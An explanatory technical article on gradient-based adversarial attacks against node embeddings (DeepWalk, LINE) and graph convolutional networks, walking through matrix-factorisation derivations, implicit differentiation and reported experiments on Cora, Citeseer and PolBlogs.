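# Gradient attacks on node embeddings and graph neural networks

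## What are node embeddings and graph neural networks, and what is an attack on them?

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, such as people and their friendships or scientific papers and their citations. Many machine-learning systems take a graph as input and predict something about it, such as the topic of a paper or the next friend to recommend to a user. An adversarial attack on such a system is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the predictions wrong. A gradient attack chooses this change by treating the entries of the tables that describe the graph as variables and taking the derivative of some measure of error with respect to each entry. It then alters the few entries that, according to their derivatives, would increase the error most.

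Attacks usually target two families of model, both of which start from the same kind of table. Unsupervised node embeddings, mainly DeepWalk and LINE, turn each node into a short vector. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a node's output from the node's own features and those of its neighbours.

### A graph as two tables

Suppose four papers, numbered 1 to 4, are the nodes of a graph, and a link joins two papers if either cites the other. The links are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of attributes per node. In this example, the attributes are whether the paper contains the word "neural" and whether it contains the word "theorem".

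| Node | A: 1 | A: 2 | A: 3 | A: 4 | X: "neural" | X: "theorem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The links have no direction, so A is symmetric. An edge flip adds a missing link or removes an existing one, which changes two entries of A.

### DeepWalk and LINE

A row of the adjacency matrix A is a poor description of a node, because in a network of a million users it has a million entries, nearly all of them zero, and two very similar users may have no neighbours in common. A node embedding replaces the row with a short vector, learned so that nodes close in the graph have similar vectors. The learning uses no labels, so the same vectors can later be used to classify nodes, predict links or find communities.

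*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) adapts a method from language processing. It starts a random walk from every node, moving at each step to a neighbour of the current node, picked with equal probability, until the walk reaches a set length. It then treats each walk as a sentence whose words are nodes, and applies skip-gram, a technique for learning word vectors from text. Skip-gram takes each node in the walk in turn as the centre, and its context is the T nodes before it and the T nodes after it, where T is the window size. It uses gradient descent to adjust the vectors so that the centre's vector gives a higher probability to the nodes in its context. Nodes that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

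In the small graph, one walk visits nodes 4, 3, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. With a window of T = 1, the context of node 1 is nodes 3 and 2, its direct neighbours. With T = 2, the context also includes node 4, which has no link to node 1. Real settings are much larger. For example, *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses ten walks of length 80 from each node, a window of 10 and vectors of 128 numbers.

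Computing the exact probability of a context node would require a sum over all nodes in the graph, for every pair in every window. Perozzi and colleagues avoided the sum by placing the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and predicting the path to the right leaf. The attack papers with a mathematical analysis of DeepWalk assume negative sampling instead. For each real pair, the program draws b random nodes to form false pairs, and training raises the score of the real pair and lowers the scores of the b false ones. T and b are the two settings that appear in the formulas for attacks. A popular variant, *node2vec* (2016), biases the walk with two parameters, p and q, so that it either stays near its starting point, like a breadth-first search, or moves away from it, like a depth-first search.

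*LINE* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2015) uses two kinds of nearness between nodes instead of walks. First-order proximity is the weight of the link between two nodes, or zero if they have no link. Second-order proximity is the similarity of their neighbourhoods, and so of their rows of A. Nodes 1 and 4 above have a first-order proximity of zero, but their second-order proximity is positive because both link to node 3.

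For the first kind, LINE gives each node i a vector uᵢ and models the probability of a link between i and j as

p₁(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−uᵢ · uⱼ)).

Training raises this probability for the links that exist. For the second kind, each node gets an additional vector u′ for its role as somebody else's neighbour, and the model predicts which neighbours node i has:

p₂(j | i) = exp(u′ⱼ · uᵢ) / Σₖ exp(u′ₖ · uᵢ).

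The model should make the same predictions for two nodes with the same neighbours, so training pulls their vectors together. The sum over k again runs over every node in the graph, so negative sampling again replaces it. Tang and colleagues trained the two versions separately and concatenated each node's two vectors.

*Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (2017) showed that DeepWalk and LINE with negative sampling both implicitly factorise a matrix computed from A, and that LINE is in theory DeepWalk with a window size of one. Attackers later made heavy use of this result.

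### The graph convolutional network

DeepWalk and LINE ignore X. The standard simple GNN, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, uses both tables and trains directly on the task. With two layers its formula is

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. X holds the features, and the weight matrix W₀ turns them into a set of hidden features. Â is an adjusted adjacency matrix. Kipf and Welling first put a 1 in every diagonal entry, so that each node counts among its own neighbours. They then divided the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of links of node i plus one, to keep nodes with many links from dominating the sums. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows.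 ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second Â combines neighbouring rows again, W₁ turns the hidden features into one score per class, and softmax converts each node's scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Row v of Z contains the predicted class probabilities for node v.

In the small graph, Â gives node 4 a weight of 1/2 on itself and 1/√8, about 0.35, on node 3. Its row of the product ÂX is therefore (0.35, 0.85). The 0.35 is its value for the word "neural", which comes entirely from node 3 because node 4's paper never uses the word. This smoothing helps when linked nodes mostly share a class, a property known as homophily. The formula multiplies by Â twice, so each prediction depends on the features of nodes up to two links away.

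Kipf and Welling trained the weights to reduce the error on a few labelled nodes, 20 per class in their citation networks, with the features and links of all the other nodes available during training. A matters to an attacker because it appears in the formula alongside the weights, so anyone who can differentiate the error with respect to W₀ can also differentiate it with respect to A.

### From images to graphs

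The idea of differentiating with respect to the input came from work on images. Training a network means computing the derivative of its error with respect to the weights and moving the weights downhill. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, left the weights alone and moved the image uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the error of a network with weights θ on an image x whose true label is y. The sign keeps only the direction of the derivative for each pixel, so every pixel shifts by the same small ε. In a demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent. This changed the classification, although the picture looked the same. Such small shifts can change the output because their effects add up. If n pixels feed into a unit through weights of average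 size m, shifts of ε in the right directions change the unit's input by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel moves further than ε. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, this "fast gradient sign method" raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Each link in a graph is either 0 or 1, so an attacker who changes an entry of A has to move it all the way from one value to the other, whereas the derivative describes the effect of a very small change. The attacker also can't spread small changes over all the entries and has to rely on a handful of flips. A graph of 2,708 nodes, the size of a common test set, has about 3.7 million pairs to flip, and trying every set of even five pairs is hopeless. Gradient attacks let the entries take any value while they compute the derivative, and then flip whole links. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks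 on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, considered gradient methods unsuited to graphs because links are discrete. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, shared the objection and added that the sampling of random walks is not differentiable.

The other difference is that the nodes depend on one another. Changing one photograph does not affect how a trained network classifies another. But suppose someone adds a link between papers 1 and 4 in the small graph. Node 4's row of ÂX moves from (0.35, 0.85) to (0.58, 0.62), so "neural" now weighs almost as much as "theorem". The rows of nodes 2 and 3 also change, though neither gained or lost a link, because Â divides by the degrees of their neighbours. Zügner and colleagues noted that this dependence might make a prediction harder to change, because it rests on many nodes, or might let the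 effects of a single manipulation spread through the graph. It does give attackers more options. A fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts can use them to change the prediction for an account the fraudster does not control.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Changes to A are structure attacks and changes to X are feature attacks. A budget Δ caps their number. Zügner and colleagues required that

Σ |X − X′| + Σ |A − A′| ≤ Δ,

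where the primes mark the tables after the attack and the second sum counts each link once. A small budget does not guarantee an inconspicuous change, and no human can inspect a large graph the way one inspects a photograph. They therefore also rejected any change that visibly altered the distribution of degrees, or that gave a node a feature which seldom occurs alongside its existing ones. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, restricted flips to pairs of nodes already near each other in the graph, on the grounds that befriending someone with whom one has no friend in common looks suspicious.

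A targeted attack aims at chosen nodes or links, while a general attack tries to lower prediction quality across the whole graph. For link prediction, *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls these integrity and availability attacks, respectively. A targeted attack is direct if it changes the target's own links or features and indirect if it works only through other nodes. The usual measure for a targeted node is its classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus the highest score of any other class. A node with a score of 0.7 for the true class and 0.2 for the next-highest class has a margin of 0.5. The attack succeeds if the margin falls below zero.

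Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the victim model has already been trained on the clean graph, and the attacker changes the graph on which it then makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the victim model trains on it.

Attacks on DeepWalk and LINE are normally poisoning attacks, because there is hardly anything to evade. A trained GCN is a function: given a changed A, it returns new outputs from the old weights. What DeepWalk produces is a list of vectors, one per node, with no rule for computing a vector from a changed graph. A flipped link makes no difference until the owner learns the vectors again. The attacker must therefore anticipate the relearning, which Bojchevski and Günnemann wrote as a problem with two levels:

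choose A′ to maximise L(A′, Z\*), where Z\* is the Z that minimises L(A′, Z).

L is the embedding's own training loss, which the attacker tries to increase, and Z is the table of vectors. Each candidate graph A′ has its own best embedding Z\*, so a naive search would retrain the model for every flip it considered. Poisoning matters for GNNs too. The nodes to classify are usually already part of the graph during training, so Zügner and colleagues regarded evasion as the less realistic case.

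*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions now in general use for what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and computes the attack on that. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. An attack transfers when it is computed on one model and also harms another. Older papers use these terms more loosely. Dai and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker can query the victim model and read its predictions, while Chen and colleagues use the term for any attack computed on a GCN and then tried on a different method.

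The attackers described in the papers are mostly cheats. Zügner and colleagues mention spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews, and Sun and colleagues mention a producer who wants a recommendation system to suggest a product to more users. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a criminal acquires well-regarded contacts online because a credit model has learned that people connected to good borrowers tend to be good borrowers. The same mathematics can also be used to protect privacy, which is the motive Chen and colleagues give. A person who does not want network analysis to reveal their political leaning or membership of a community could rewire a few links so that the analysis misclassifies them.

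### The test graphs

Three graphs recur throughout this literature. Cora and Citeseer are citation networks of scientific papers, divided into seven and six classes respectively. Each paper's features record which words it contains, out of 1,433 possible words in Cora and 3,703 in Citeseer in the versions that Kipf and Welling used. PolBlogs is a network of American political blogs in two classes, with links taken from their front pages. The data used under these names vary between papers, and the counts of nodes and links differ across four of them.

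| Paper | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipf and Welling | 2,708 / 5,429 | 3,327 / 4,732 | – |
| Zügner and colleagues | 2,810 / 7,981 | 2,110 / 3,757 | 1,222 / 16,714 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,708 / 5,429 | 3,312 / 4,732 | 1,490 / 19,090 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 2,810 / 15,962 | 2,110 / 7,336 | 1,222 / 33,428 |

Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected piece of each graph, so their Citeseer and PolBlogs are smaller. Their "Cora" is Cora-ML, a different extract that has more nodes than the usual Cora even after this trimming. Bojchevski and Günnemann evidently counted each link twice, once in each direction, since they equate 250 flips on Cora with 3.1% of the links. Sun and colleagues list Cora with 2,708 nodes and 2,708 links, presumably a misprint.

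These differences affect how to interpret a result. The average paper in the common version of Cora has four links and the average blog in PolBlogs has more than 25, so five flips can outnumber all of a Cora paper's links but are only about a fifth of a typical blog's. Cora and Citeseer are still in use. Ngo and colleagues used both in 2026, along with four other graphs, but not PolBlogs.

### The papers of 2018

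Attacks on GNNs came before attacks on the older, simpler embeddings. Zügner and colleagues released Nettack, their attack on GNNs, in May 2018, and Dai and colleagues followed in June with attacks based on reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms and gradients. The manuscript by Chen and colleagues that introduced the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) has a submission date of 18 August. Bojchevski and Günnemann released the first version of their paper in September, though it was not published at a conference until 2019, and Sun and colleagues released theirs in October.

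All five papers thus appeared within about half a year, and the two lines of work overlapped from the start. The Nettack paper had already tested its altered graphs on DeepWalk. Although FGA's title says "network embedding", the method takes its gradients from a trained GCN and then tests the changed graph on DeepWalk, LINE and other methods. Chen and colleagues counted the GCN itself as an embedding method. Bojchevski and Günnemann, and separately Sun and colleagues, developed the first attacks derived from the embeddings' own objectives. Each group presented its study as the first on the robustness of unsupervised embeddings, most likely because they were working at the same time.

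## How can a gradient be taken through DeepWalk or LINE?

An attacker wants the derivative of a trained embedding with respect to one entry of A. This is hard to compute for DeepWalk for two reasons. First, DeepWalk samples its walks, and a walk either crosses a link or doesn't. A tiny change in a link's weight therefore nearly always leaves the walks unchanged and occasionally makes one of them jump to a different node, so the walks have no useful derivative with respect to the weight. Second, the embedding vectors are the result of an optimisation, as they are in LINE.

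The attacker can replace the random walks with their long-run average, which is a smooth function of the adjacency matrix A. The attacker then differentiates the condition that the trained embeddings satisfy, rather than the training steps.

### The matrix behind the walks

The smooth function comes from *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, in which Qiu and colleagues derived the matrix that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorizes when trained on graph data. Levy and Goldberg had already done this for words, and *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) gave an earlier derivation for DeepWalk.

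Second-order LINE is the easier case. Let z be the product uᵢ · cⱼ, where cⱼ is node j's context vector, written u′ⱼ earlier. The part of the training objective that concerns the pair i, j is

ℓ(z) = Aᵢⱼ log g(z) + b (dᵢdⱼ / vol) log g(−z), with g(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here dᵢ is the sum of row i of A, without the extra one that the GCN adds, and vol is the sum of all entries of A, which is twice the number of links. The first term belongs to the real link and the second to the false pairs, in proportion to how often the b random draws put i and j together. The derivative is zero where exp(z) = vol · Aᵢⱼ / (b dᵢdⱼ). Collecting these optimal scores in a matrix Z, with D the diagonal matrix of degrees and the logarithm taken entry by entry, gives

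LINE: Z = log( vol · D⁻¹AD⁻¹ ) − log b.

DeepWalk needs one more ingredient. The matrix P = D⁻¹A holds the probability that a walker at i steps to j, and its power Pʳ holds the probability of getting from i to j in r steps. As the walks become endlessly long, the counts of node pairs in their windows settle down, and the matrix becomes

For DeepWalk, Z = log( (vol / T) · (Σᵣ Pʳ) · D⁻¹ ) − log b, where r runs from 1 to the window size T.

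Apart from the constant log b, both formulas compare how often two nodes occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The formulas are the same when T = 1. In the small graph of four papers, papers 1 and 4 have no link, so LINE's formula for that pair contains the logarithm of zero. DeepWalk with T = 2 also counts the route through paper 3, so the number inside its logarithm is 2/3.

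Training then amounts to finding two tables, U for the node vectors and C for the context vectors, whose product UCᵀ is as close to Z as their small width allows. (Sun and colleagues write X and Y for these tables, but X already stands for node features here. Z is now the co-occurrence matrix.)

The result applies to an idealised DeepWalk, with endless walks, vectors long enough for every product to take its best value independently, and a connected graph that is not bipartite, meaning that its nodes do not split into two groups with links only between the groups. For LINE, Qiu and colleagues also assumed that false pairs are drawn in proportion to degree, while the actual program uses the degree to the power 3/4. Replacing the training loss with plain squared error introduces another difference because, as *Riemannian Optimization for Skip-Gram Negative Sampling* (2017) points out, skip-gram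 gives different pairs different weights and squared error weights them equally. When Qiu and colleagues factorised the matrix explicitly, in a method called NetMF, the vectors classified nodes better than those of DeepWalk and LINE, by up to 50% in relative terms. So the matrix captures something that matters to the embeddings, but its factors are not interchangeable with the vectors that the original programs produce, and an attack derived from Z still has to be tested on the real DeepWalk and LINE.

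Pairs that never occur together have an entry of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. NetMF avoids this by raising every entry below 1 to 1 before taking the logarithm, which makes the result zero. With b = 1, the 2/3 for papers 1 and 4 would also be raised to 1, so a small change in it would have no effect. Sun and colleagues instead leave the zero entries out of the fit.

### From the loss to the links

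The attack by Sun and colleagues begins with a loss that the attacker wants to make small. They scored a pair of nodes by the product uᵢ · uⱼ, which they call a cosine similarity (it equals the cosine only if all vectors have length one). To separate a chosen pair, the attacker takes the score itself as the loss L. To bring the pair together, the attacker takes minus the score. For general damage to link prediction, the loss is

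L = Σ uᵢ · uⱼ over true links − Σ uᵢ · uⱼ over false ones,

where both sums run over the pairs that will later test the embedding. A smaller L means lower scores for links that exist and higher scores for links that do not.

The effect of A on L passes through Z and then through U, so the chain rule splits the derivative into three factors:

∂L/∂A = ∂L/∂U · ∂U/∂Z · ∂Z/∂A.

The factor ∂L/∂U is immediate. If L is uᵢ · uⱼ, its derivative with respect to uᵢ is uⱼ.

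The middle factor is the derivative of an optimisation's solution with respect to its data. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) distinguishes two ways to compute such a derivative. A program can unroll the training, recording every step and differentiating through them all, or it can differentiate the equations that hold at the solution. Sun and colleagues took the second approach, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a problem without constraints, these require only that the derivative of the training loss be zero. Suppose a solution x satisfies F(x, p) = 0 for data p. If p shifts by a small dp, x must shift by some dx that keeps F at zero, and solving for dx gives the derivative. The implicit function theorem guarantees that this works near the solution if the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to x is invertible, a condition that *Flexible Differentiable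 Optimization via Model Transformations* (2022) states in full.

For the squared-error fit, the condition on node i's vector is

Σⱼ (Zᵢⱼ − uᵢ · cⱼ) cⱼ = 0,

with the sum over the entries of row i that take part in the fit. Treating the context vectors as constants and differentiating gives

∂uᵢ/∂Zᵢⱼ = ( Σₖ cₖcₖᵀ )⁻¹ cⱼ.

This is ordinary least squares. In an example where each vector is a single number, node i has two neighbours with context values 1 and 2. Their squares sum to 5, so raising the second entry of Z by 0.1 raises uᵢ by 0.1 × 2/5 = 0.04. If the other member of the target pair has the value 3, the pair's score rises by 3 × 0.04 = 0.12.

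*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) had used nearly the same derivative against recommendation systems that factorise a table of users and ratings. The attacker adds fake users and adjusts their ratings. The paper credits the technique to earlier poisoning attacks on other kinds of model and calls its gradient approximate.

What remains is ∂Z/∂A. Sun and colleagues treated D and vol as constants here. For LINE each entry of Z then depends on one entry of A, through a logarithm, and the derivative is

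∂Zᵢⱼ/∂Aᵢⱼ = 1/Aᵢⱼ.

For DeepWalk the work lies in the powers of P. Writing P′ for a small change in P, the change in Pʳ is

(Pʳ)′ = P′Pʳ⁻¹ + P P′Pʳ⁻² + … + Pʳ⁻¹P′.

The sum has one term for each of the r steps at which a walk can use the altered link. One link can therefore affect the entries of Z for many pairs of nodes, including pairs that include neither of its endpoints.

With the derivative in hand, the attacker lets the links take any weight between 0 and 1 and repeats the step

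A ← clip( A − s · ∂L/∂A ),

where s is a step size and clipping returns every entry to the range from 0 to 1. This is projected gradient descent. Li and colleagues' attacker could nearly stop here, since a rating can take any value in a range. A link can't. To add links, Sun and colleagues looked at the pairs with no link in the original graph and picked those whose final weight was closest to 1. To delete links, they picked the existing ones whose weight had fallen closest to 0. They rounded once, at the end. Rounding every few steps would lose less, they noted, but might take longer to converge.

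The computation is heavy because every absent link needs its own entry, so the table can no longer be stored as a short list of links. Bojchevski and Günnemann judged the quadratic time and memory requirements infeasible for large graphs, which is partly why they estimated changes in eigenvalues instead. *IGA-LWP* (2026), an attack on the prediction of link weights, also avoids this computation. It computes its gradients on a separate model, then tests the altered graphs on DeepWalk and node2vec.

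### What the shortcuts leave out

Three simplifications in this derivation deserve a check: the constant degrees and volume, the constant context vectors, and the starting value for absent links.

A path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, is enough to test the constant degrees. The degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1 and the volume is 6. With b = 1, LINE's formula gives Z₁₂ = log(6 × 1 / (1 × 2)) = log 3. Sun and colleagues' derivative of this entry in the weight of link 1–2 is 1/A₁₂ = +1. But extra weight on the link also raises both degrees, and it raises the volume twice over, because the link occupies two entries of A. The full derivative is

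2/vol + 1/A₁₂ − 1/d₁ − 1/d₂ = 2/6 + 1 − 1 − 1/2 = −1/6.

The sign has changed, and doubling the weight of the link confirms it. The true value of Z₁₂ falls from log 3, about 1.10, to log(8/3), about 0.98, while the simplified formula predicts a rise to log 6, about 1.79. The true value falls because node 2 is node 1's only neighbour. Every step from node 1 already leads to node 2, so more weight on the link can't make that step more likely. The extra weight does make walks visit node 2 more often overall, so the two nodes' co-occurrence exceeds chance by less.

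For the middle link, 2–3, the same sum is 2/6 + 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = +1/3, which has the right sign but is a third of the size. In an unweighted graph, a link's effect on its own entry reverses sign only if one of its ends has no other link. Even then, it does not reverse if all links in the graph share one node. Nodes with only one link are presumably common in citation networks and rare in dense social networks.

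Treating degrees as constant also ignores the effect of a new link on a node's existing links. Adding a link at node i makes a random walk at i less likely to move to each of its other neighbours. If D is held fixed, those probabilities don't fall, so row i of P sums to more than one after the link is added.

Treating the context vectors as constant is easier to justify. Stretching all the node vectors and shrinking the context vectors to match leaves the product UCᵀ unchanged, so the two tables together have no single best solution and the implicit function theorem does not apply to them jointly. Fixing C removes the ambiguity, but then only row i of U responds to a change in row i of Z. In LINE, with degrees and context vectors both constant, only a target's own links affect its vector, so the gradient for an indirect attack is exactly zero. Sun and colleagues report indirect attacks on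 single pairs only for DeepWalk. They don't say why, but the zero gradient for LINE would explain it.

LINE's fit leaves out the entries of Z for absent links, so no gradient reaches those links. Sun and colleagues therefore started them at a small positive weight, for example 0.001. This also makes it possible to invert the matrix that the derivative requires. With vectors of 128 numbers and a node with four neighbours, the sum of four terms cₖcₖᵀ has a rank of at most four, so it has no inverse until the filled-in pairs add their terms. Li and colleagues had avoided the problem with a regularisation term, a penalty on long vectors that adds a constant to the diagonal.

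The small starting weight given to absent links distorts the scale of the gradient, however. For LINE, 1/Aᵢⱼ is 1 for an existing link and 1,000 for an absent one, and it would have been 10,000 had the starting weight been 0.0001 instead of 0.001. Moving a weight from 0.001 to 1, or back, changes Zᵢⱼ by log 1,000, or about 6.9. The starting gradient therefore exaggerates the effect of an addition about 145 times and understates that of a deletion by a factor of about seven. An attacker who ranked all possible flips by gradient would almost never delete a link. Sun and colleagues ran additions and deletions as separate attacks, so they did not have to compare the two, and all absent links start with the same factor of 1,000.

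The problem is smaller for DeepWalk, because its longer walks already connect many unlinked pairs. For papers 1 and 4 in the small graph, with T = 2 and constant degrees, the derivative is 3 even when the absent link starts at zero. If every absent pair in Cora starts at 0.001, however, these weights add about 2.7 in total to each row, which has about four real links. A walker on that starting graph, with degrees recomputed, would follow an absent link in about 40% of its steps.

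Later work shows that some of these shortcuts are avoidable. To recover a graph from its embedding, Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021), in *DeepWalking Backwards*, also needed the derivative of DeepWalk's matrix with respect to A. They used software to differentiate the entire formula, including the degrees, and applied a correction at every step to keep the total volume at its known value. They did not differentiate the factorisation, because they considered that computationally demanding and numerically unstable. For that step, *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) offers a tool that automatically derives the implicit gradient from optimality conditions written in Python.

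### Damage to link prediction

To measure general damage, Sun and colleagues hid 15% of a graph's links and drew an equal number of unlinked pairs. They split these pairs into a test set and a validation set, and tested whether the embedding scored the hidden links higher than the unlinked pairs. They measured this by average precision, which is 1 if every hidden link ranks above every unlinked pair and about 0.5 if the order is random. They retrained the actual DeepWalk and LINE on each altered graph, with 128 numbers per vector. These are the scores after 300 changes.

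| Graph | Method | Clean | Random additions | Chosen additions | Random deletions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Cora | LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.433 | 0.918 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer | LINE | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.570 | 0.893 | 0.880 |

Adding 300 links chosen by the gradient reduces DeepWalk to chance level on Cora and below chance on Citeseer, where false links then tend to outrank true ones, while adding 300 random links has almost no effect. Much of the drop on Cora comes early, with DeepWalk's score falling from 0.917 to 0.832 after 25 added links and to 0.666 after 100. A simple rule that links the nodes with the most neighbours lowers it only to 0.904 with 300 links. Despite its shortcuts, the gradient clearly finds harmful links that random choice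 and the degree rule miss. The same altered graphs also harmed embedding methods other than the one attacked.

Two features of the experiment make the results look more alarming than they should. First, the loss includes the pairs on which Sun and colleagues then measured the damage. The attacker could not flip those pairs but knew which ones would be scored, information that neither of the rival rules for adding links had. A score of 0.503 therefore means that the attack ruined the ranking of the chosen test pairs, and the rest of the embedding may have been damaged less. Second, 300 links is more than the abstract's "few edges" suggests. Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, count 5,069 links in the largest connected component of Cora and 3,668 in that of Citeseer, so the budget is roughly 6% and 8% of all links, and somewhat more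 of those left after hiding the test pairs.

Deletions are much weaker, and against LINE the method barely earns its keep. On Citeseer, 300 chosen deletions bring LINE to 0.880 and 300 random ones bring it to 0.893. On Cora, with budgets of up to 100, random deletions actually did more harm than chosen ones. (The two rule-based attacks that delete links from Cora have nearly identical rows for LINE, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

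Adding links may do more damage than deleting them mainly because an attacker has millions of pairs to choose from when adding and only a few thousand when deleting. The advantage of additions also depends on the task. Mara and colleagues tested rule-based and random attacks, which don't use gradients, on nine embedding methods, including DeepWalk and LINE. In node classification, additions did more damage than deletions up to a budget of about 20% of the links, and less beyond that. Deletions did slightly more damage when the embeddings were used to reconstruct the original links.

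### Moving a single pair

For targeted attacks, Sun and colleagues picked 32 pairs per setting and averaged the change in score. They used Cora, Citeseer and a Facebook network with 4,039 people and 88,234 links. Averaging matters because embeddings vary between runs even without an attack. *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020) reports that repeated runs of one algorithm on the same graph produced substantially different geometry and classified many individual nodes differently, though overall accuracy hardly changed.

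When the attacker could add links directly to the two target nodes, i and j, to raise their score, the gradient attack beat random additions by a wide margin but did only about as well as an attack based on personalised PageRank. That method ranks nodes by how often a random walker visits them if it keeps jumping back to a chosen starting point, and the attack linked the top-ranked nodes to one or other of the targets. Sun and colleagues found that their gradient attack had joined i to the neighbours of j and j to the neighbours of i. An attacker could have thought of this strategy without a derivative, so computing one seems an unnecessarily laborious approach for this goal.

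Adding links to lower a similarity score had more mixed results. Against LINE, the attack did better than adding random links. Against DeepWalk, it did better on Facebook only when it added many links, and on Cora it did about as well as random additions, which already cut similarity scores by as much as 0.8. This may be because the gradient treats node degrees as constant, so it misses how new links at a node draw random walks away from its old neighbours and lower its similarity to them. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

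Indirect attacks on DeepWalk, which leave both targets' own links unchanged, also worked. To raise a score, the method added links between the neighbours of one target and the neighbours of the other. On average, it outperformed random changes, both when adding links and when deleting them.

A co-author network gives some idea of which links the gradient picks out. Sun and colleagues built one from the 500 most prolific authors at machine learning and data mining conferences and the 500 most prolific at computer security conferences. It had 27,260 links within the two fields and 1,014 between them. In one test, the attacker tried to lower the similarity between John C. Mitchell, a security researcher at Stanford, and Trevor Hastie, a Stanford statistician in the machine-learning group, by deleting links that involved neither of them. The similarity score fell from 0.67 to 0.37. The method's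 top two choices lay on the shortest path between the two men, and several of its choices were links between the fields. The test covers one pair and doesn't compare the drop with the variation between runs, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measure of its effect.

The test of general damage is more informative. Of the 40 links ranked highest for addition, 39 joined authors from different fields. About 53% of the unlinked pairs in this network are between fields, so a random choice would have produced around 21. Sun and colleagues suggested that links between the communities disrupt the flow of information on which the embedding relies. Chanpuriya and colleagues reported a compatible result. Graphs recovered from their embeddings had often lost particular links, but their communities were intact and sometimes sharper than in the original. If an embedding mainly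 records communities, an attacker does the most damage by blurring them, and adding a random link inside a community would have little effect.

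## Can the damage from an edge be estimated without a gradient?

An attacker who flips whole links needs to know how much worse the retrained embedding becomes after a flip, but a gradient gives only the effect of a tiny change in a link's weight. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings*, the first version of their 2019 conference paper, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) estimated the damage from a flip using the eigenvalues of the graph. They also built a gradient attack on the same loss, so the two methods can be compared directly.

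### From two levels to one

In compact form, their two-level problem is

max over A′ of [ min over E of L(A′, E) ], with at most f flips.

Here E is the table of node vectors and L is DeepWalk's training loss. We use E because Z now stands for the co-occurrence matrix. The attacker needs a graph on which even the best retrained vectors have a high loss.

The factorisation result makes the training unnecessary. If DeepWalk amounts to approximating the co-occurrence matrix Z with K numbers per node, then linear algebra gives the error of the best approximation without anyone having to find the vectors. Any matrix is a sum of layers, each the product of one column and one row, and a layer's singular value measures its strength. The best approximation keeps the K strongest layers and discards the others, so the loss is

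L₁ = √( Σ σₚ² ), where p runs from K + 1 to the number of nodes N.

Suppose the singular values are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and K is 2. The loss is √(4 + 1), about 2.24. A flip that changed the values to 5, 3, 3 and 2 would raise the loss to √(9 + 4), about 3.61. The formula no longer contains E, so only A′ is left to choose.

### The gradient version

Even so, recomputing the singular values for each of several million possible flips would take far too long, and differentiating through the decomposition is awkward. Bojchevski and Günnemann used a standard approximation from perturbation theory. Z is symmetric, so its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. If Z changes by a small ΔZ, the eigenvalue for the eigenvector v becomes roughly vᵀ(Z + ΔZ)v, with v held fixed. Putting these estimates into L₁ gives a second loss, L₂, which differs from L₁ by at most the square root of the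 sum of the squared entries of ΔZ. L₂ has a usable derivative with respect to A.

They still looked for something better, because the derivative describes only a small change in a link and needs the full N × N table A.

### A formula for one flip

Their closed-form version starts from the eigenvalues of the graph itself. It uses the generalised eigenproblem

Au = λDu,

where D is again the diagonal matrix of degrees. The vector u assigns a number to each node, and the equation requires that the average of u over a node's neighbours be λ times the node's own number. One step of a random walk therefore multiplies u by λ, and r steps multiply it by λʳ. DeepWalk counts all steps up to the window size T, so what matters is the sum

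h(λ) = λ + λ² + λ³ + …, with T terms.

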